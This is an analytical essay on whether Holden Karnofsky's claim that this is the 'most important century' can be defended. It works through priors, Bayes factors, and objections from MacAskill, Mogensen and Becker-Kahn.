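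Karnofsky argues that even true dynamism could make this century the most important. Suppose lock-in, unlimited competition and dynamism are equally likely today, and this century determines which one we get. If we get dynamism, later events may be enormously interesting, but the decision that made them possible could still matter most, because one of the other futures might have shaped the galaxy instead. This is reasonable, since preventing a permanent dictatorship could matter as much as founding one. But it is a broader claim than the one in the supplement, where Karnofsky gave at least a 25% chance to a century in which values become locked in. Under that definition, dynamism would make the second meaning false.

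The asymmetry he describes also makes true dynamism unstable. If open societies keep getting chances to lock themselves in, the future stays open only while something stops them. Permanent safeguards would lock in openness itself, and creating them could count toward this century's importance. Without such safeguards, people in some later century would probably make the final choice, and that century would have a better claim to be the most important. MacAskill wants to keep the choice open for now. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that locking in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors we can't yet see.

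Even the broader claim could be false. All three futures might still be possible in 2100, or competition might have been unavoidable from the start, so that nothing people did this century affected the result. Finnveden and colleagues also mention the possibility that all institutions willing to think hard about ethics would eventually reach similar conclusions, in which case their starting values would hardly matter.

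Human extinction is a less obvious example. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived us, and about 50% likely that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. In either case, our extinction this century would prevent humans from settling the galaxy but wouldn't fix the values of whoever did.

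MacAskill's 2025 essay also contains a more exact way to ask how much lock-in is "enough". He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100² = 2,500. Reducing it by a third, to about 1,667, is equivalent to moving the odds from 50:50 to roughly 79:21. That is a large change for one century, but two thirds of the variance would remain. If most of that were removed in a single later century, more would be settled then than in ours.

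## Can the superlative be defended, and does it need to be literally true?

Calling this century the most important means ranking it above every other century, and Karnofsky's August 2021 post on the burden of proof estimates how many there are. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and about five million years, depending on who counts as human, which makes 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, the total is 1,000 to 100,000, so the prior probability that this century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions of centuries and the probability falls below 1 in 10,000,000. Karnofsky says this argument comes close to capturing what used to make him most hesitant.

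He then narrows the question. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced programmable computers and spacecraft. He therefore finds it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to be launched at some time in the next 100,000 years, or to give a 10% chance to a launch in the next 10,000. Spread evenly over 1,000 centuries in the first case and 100 in the second, both give each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Karnofsky admits that this is still about 100 times short of his own 15-30%. (The gap is in fact 150 to 300 times.)

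The narrower question is easier to answer because it is about when an event will happen and doesn't require a way to rank centuries. But it assumes that the century of the launch is the most important one. If the values that spread across the galaxy became fixed long before or after the launch, another century would have a better claim.

### How much evidence would be enough?

MacAskill makes the argument about people instead of centuries. He uses philosopher Nick Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random sample from everyone in the relevant group. For example, if you live in Scotland and have no evidence about how funny you are, your chance of being among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. If humans settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, each with the Earth's present population, there would be a trillion trillion people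 to come, and your chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be 1 in 100 million.

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer gives a popular version of the argument. To correct people who think the present is special, he adds that only about 7% of all the humans who have ever existed are alive now. But 7% is a large share for one generation, and far more than the 1 in 500 or less that this century gets if every past century counts equally. The prior therefore depends a great deal on whether one counts people or centuries.

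Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. If someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals them face up, the chance of any particular order is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you should believe the order you see. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as "decisive". Moving from a probability of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. He doesn't believe informal arguments about future technology can be anywhere near that strong.

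Karnofsky needs much less, because he starts from 1 in 1,000. In odds, that is 1 to 999, and 15% is 15 to 85, so the factor required is

(15/85) ÷ (1/999) ≈ 176.

To reach 30%, the figure is about 430. These figures are still high, but most of the disagreement between the two writers comes from their different starting points.

MacAskill's concessions bring him close to Karnofsky's starting point. He thinks the best argument that the present is unusually influential is how fast the economy is growing. If it grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁹ times today's economy, so rapid growth must be confined to a short period. He accepts that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period should see at least a 10% chance that the present is among the most influential 10,000 years. Spread over 100 centuries, that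 is 1 in 1,000 for each, the same as Karnofsky's figure. MacAskill's remaining objection is that fast growth doesn't favour this century over others in the next few millennia.

Evidence about AI has to do that. Even with the cautious Open Philanthropy forecast of 20% by 2100, multiplying by Karnofsky's one-in-four chance that enough lock-in would follow gives the second meaning a probability of 5%, fifty times the starting figure. The one-in-four estimate is a rough judgement, and the timing of AI is better supported, so a sceptic about priors would do better to question the lock-in.

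MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy", which is worse than unlikely. Just as cards dealt in perfect order should make you suspect that nobody shuffled them, seeming to be among the most influential people ever should make you suspect your reasoning. People notice the importance of what is happening around them more easily than the importance of distant events, and those who want more action against extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. He cites the Qin philosopher Li Si, who urged his ruler to conquer the feudal lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

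How much this matters depends on how often people in other centuries find equally good arguments. Suppose people in the most important century would certainly find one. If the claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the argument raises it to at least 15% only if people find an equally good one in at most about one in 176 of the other centuries. If they find one in every tenth century, the probability is about 1%. Li Si's example shows that people in other centuries have made such claims, but he had nothing like Karnofsky's account of how the present could affect the whole galaxy.

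Karnofsky responds that somebody presumably lives in the most important century, and we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead those people to deny it. This is a good reason not to dismiss the claim without looking at the evidence. But it doesn't reduce the evidence needed, since a way of reasoning that misleads people in one century may still lead people in thousands of others to the right answer.

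### Short futures and long ones

Mogensen objects to how the prior is calculated when the length of the future is uncertain. If there are N centuries left, including this one, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives this century a 1/N chance of being the most important of them. When N is uncertain, the correct prior is the average of 1/N across possible futures, E(1/N), rather than 1 divided by the average N, 1/E(N).

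The two can be very far apart. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that ten million more will follow. Then

E(1/N) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000,001 ≈ 0.1

1/E(N) = 1/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10,000,001) ≈ 1 in 9 million.

Mogensen suggests that MacAskill's 2019 post used the second method. MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which made the expected number of centuries a million and the prior 1 in a million. The later essay avoids the mistake only because its wording, which Mogensen criticises, assumes a vast future. If there is one chance in ten that no further generation will follow the 7.7 billion people alive today, Mogensen calculates, the prior is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

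In the worked example, almost all of the 0.1 comes from the case in which this century is the last, so no later century can be more important. That supports the first meaning, which counts the end of civilisation as a qualifying outcome, but not the second, which requires a civilisation lasting billions of years. If you assume that long future, the prior returns to about 1 in 10 million, and Karnofsky has to rely on signs that we live unusually early in that future.

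The 0.1 also leaves out past centuries. Mogensen has a good reason for this, since a donor can pass resources only to later people, but Karnofsky says "of all time". With at least 500 earlier centuries included, even humanity's last century would have only a 1 in 501 chance of being the most important, and the 0.1 would fall to about 1 in 5,000. To exclude those centuries, Karnofsky needs his separate argument that people in the past could not foresee how their actions would affect the transition.

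The first meaning has another advantage, which Mogensen doesn't discuss. Because it concerns humans as we know them, the relevant N is the number of centuries in which they remain the main force in events. If digital people take over in 2080 and flourish for a billion years, the count for humans still stops at this century. The prior is then no great obstacle, but it isn't independent support either, because it depends on the chance that humans lose their central role before 2100, which is what Karnofsky set out to estimate.

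### How much could happen in one century?

All these calculations assume that equal stretches of calendar time, or equal numbers of people, are equally likely to matter most. The supplement on Cold Takes gives a reason to doubt this for calendar time. Karnofsky's imagined speakers, from bacteria with five billion years to digital people with a single day, illustrate how the world has sped up and might continue to. A decade might feel as long to a digital person in 2080 as a century or more does to us.

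The speakers could all be right, but that doesn't mean they are. Suppose importance can be added up. One century has a single decade worth 50 points and nine worth nothing, while another has ten decades worth 10 points each. The first contains the most important decade, but the second is the more important century, by 100 points to 50. For every speaker to be right, importance has to be concentrated around the same point in time at every scale. Continued acceleration could produce that pattern, at least until progress ran out.

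One reader raised the same question in a comment under the August post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objecting that "transformative AI is coming this century" and "this century is the most important" are very different claims. Even if AI brings a revolution at least as big as the industrial one, the reader argued, the second claim also depends on how many more of that size might come before a stable galactic civilisation. That number could change the probability of the superlative by a factor of ten or more, while making little difference to what anyone should do now. Claims about what happens after transformative AI are also easier to dismiss as speculation.

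Another reader answered that further revolutions as important as AI were more likely than not, but that many of them could happen in the same century. By analogy, the thousand years after the industrial revolution are probably the most important millennium, whether or not that revolution mattered more than farming or AI. This reader saw no real way to argue for a probability as low as 10%.

The disagreement is easy to put into numbers. Suppose there are ten revolutions to come, including AI, and each is equally likely to be the most important. At one per century, this century has a 10% chance of containing it. If AI speeds up progress so much that all ten happen before 2100, the chance is 100%. Someone who gives that acceleration a 40% chance should therefore say

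0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

So the superlative can be true even if AI isn't the greatest event of all time, as long as the greatest event follows soon after AI. But the claim then depends on how long the acceleration lasts and how much is left to discover. The first reader remained unsure about how much is left. That reader admitted to missing some of the places where Karnofsky separates his claims, but still thought that a post-human transition this century might leave a huge amount of progress for later centuries.

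Karnofsky replied that he had struggled with the wording. He thought "extraordinarily important century" failed to convey the strength of the claim to most readers, given their starting assumptions. The first reader suggested saying that this century would bring more change than in all the time since some earlier point, such as the beginning of agriculture. Karnofsky found this interesting but kept his headline. He wanted to include lock-in without making his whole case depend on it.

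The suggested wording would have been easier to defend, because people in 2100 could make a fair attempt at checking it and nobody would need to forecast the next billion years. But it doesn't mention people's ability to influence the outcome, which is central to the first meaning, so it could apply to a century of enormous change that nobody was able to steer.

### If the phrase is false

Karnofsky writes at the end of the Cold Takes supplement that he chose the phrase largely as "a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be". He mainly wants to convey the alarm he thinks people should feel at the possibility of PASTA this century, followed by a radically unfamiliar future, perhaps with a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. If he is right about that picture but wrong about the superlative, he would still consider the general idea "importantly right". The superlative could be wrong, for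 example, if something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now, or if the simulation hypothesis is correct and our world is a computer simulation.

MacAskill had already considered a similar retreat, from "the most influential time" to "an enormously influential time", and rejected it for two reasons. First, some theories can't be weakened this way. On the view he attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the arrival of superintelligence decides the whole future, so anyone who can't believe that we live at the most influential time must reject that view. Second, he argues that the difference affects what people should do, because altruists should try to send resources to a later time if it will be more influential.

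The second reason has little force against Karnofsky's example, because nobody can expect to send resources five billion years ahead. MacAskill concedes that opportunities a million years away don't matter for present decisions if we are certain that we can't pass resources that far. But a more influential 23rd century could undermine Karnofsky's fallback. If people could save for it, and if humans were still in charge when it came, the practical advice would change even though the present remained enormously important.

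The simulation example is harder to accept. If our world is a simulation, there may be no galaxy to fill, and whoever runs the simulation could switch it off. The arrival of PASTA would still matter to the people living through it, but a large part of the stakes Karnofsky wants people to notice might not exist.

### The charge of vagueness

In a 2023 critique, Spencer Becker-Kahn argued that the fallback protects the claim from criticism. Becker-Kahn had seen drafts of the series after joining a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It was surprising to Becker-Kahn that very capable colleagues accepted such an unusual worldview based on informal arguments.

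Becker-Kahn's main complaint is that Karnofsky never says what would make a century the most important. Karnofsky could have defined importance as a quantity and compared centuries by it, or given a condition that would be enough for a century to qualify. He should have stated either criterion without mentioning facts about this century. Becker-Kahn argues that the definition instead includes part of the argument, as when Karnofsky says that the century is the most important "due to" a transition and then adds that it is our chance to shape what happens. Becker-Kahn compares this to calling 4 the most important number because, as the writer will demonstrate, it equals 2 + 2.

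The supplement partly answers the complaint, because the first meaning compares centuries by the opportunity they give humans to shape what follows. One could apply that test to any century. Karnofsky doesn't say how to measure an opportunity, but MacAskill's concept of influentialness shows how to make a similar test more exact. The complaint is much stronger against the second meaning, because Karnofsky doesn't define how much lock-in is "enough". Both meanings also mix definition with argument, which is a real fault, though a reader can separate the definition from the argument with some effort.

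Becker-Kahn also objects to how Karnofsky handles the low prior. Karnofsky lists signs that this is no ordinary century, such as that current growth can't last more than about another 80 centuries, but doesn't explain why a century of fast growth should be more likely to produce transformative AI. MacAskill rejects Karnofsky's conclusion, but his essay supplies the missing step. When technology advances quickly, people get through more of the possible inventions in each century, so they are more likely to come across a decisive one.

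Another passage that troubled Becker-Kahn comes from *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, where Karnofsky says that expecting galactic settlement to take 100,000 years is, "in the scheme of things", the same as his own view. If a thousand centuries make no difference, it is unclear why this one should be singled out. A commenter replied that Karnofsky was answering people who reject his view because it puts us at too special a time, and that 100,000 years is still a tiny part of a history lasting billions. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the slower view would be less urgent for our generation. The commenter's reading is fair, but it means the passage supports only the claim that we live in an unusual era, so the case for this century in particular needs other arguments.

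Commenters also challenged the critique's opening, which suggested that Karnofsky claimed to have examined his thesis with "as much rigour as possible". One of them quoted the original sentence, in which the words describe a mindset that Karnofsky had developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky next wrote that he had invested a lot in examining the thesis, but he didn't claim that the posts themselves were as rigorous as possible. Becker-Kahn replied that the two statements together imply a rigorous examination, and that the critique deliberately didn't say the same about the writing. The implication is reasonable, but the opening was easy to misread, and another commenter who had thought it was about the posts corrected their own comment. This dispute doesn't affect the complaint about the missing criterion.

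Becker-Kahn asks whether Karnofsky was using the fallback to excuse himself, more or less retroactively, from ever having to establish his title. But Karnofsky had published the fallback together with his odds in 2021, two years before the critique. He could also still be proved wrong, because both the picture and the fallback fail if nobody develops anything like PASTA by 2100, or if people develop it and life stays recognisable with humans in charge.

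The criticism is stronger against how people use the phrase. Becker-Kahn noted that in 2023 Karnofsky was still writing about how governments could "help with the most important century", and in August 2025 the podcast Clearer Thinking used it as the title of an interview with him. Someone who sees the phrase there isn't told the odds, and has no reason to suspect that Karnofsky gave it less than an even chance of being true.
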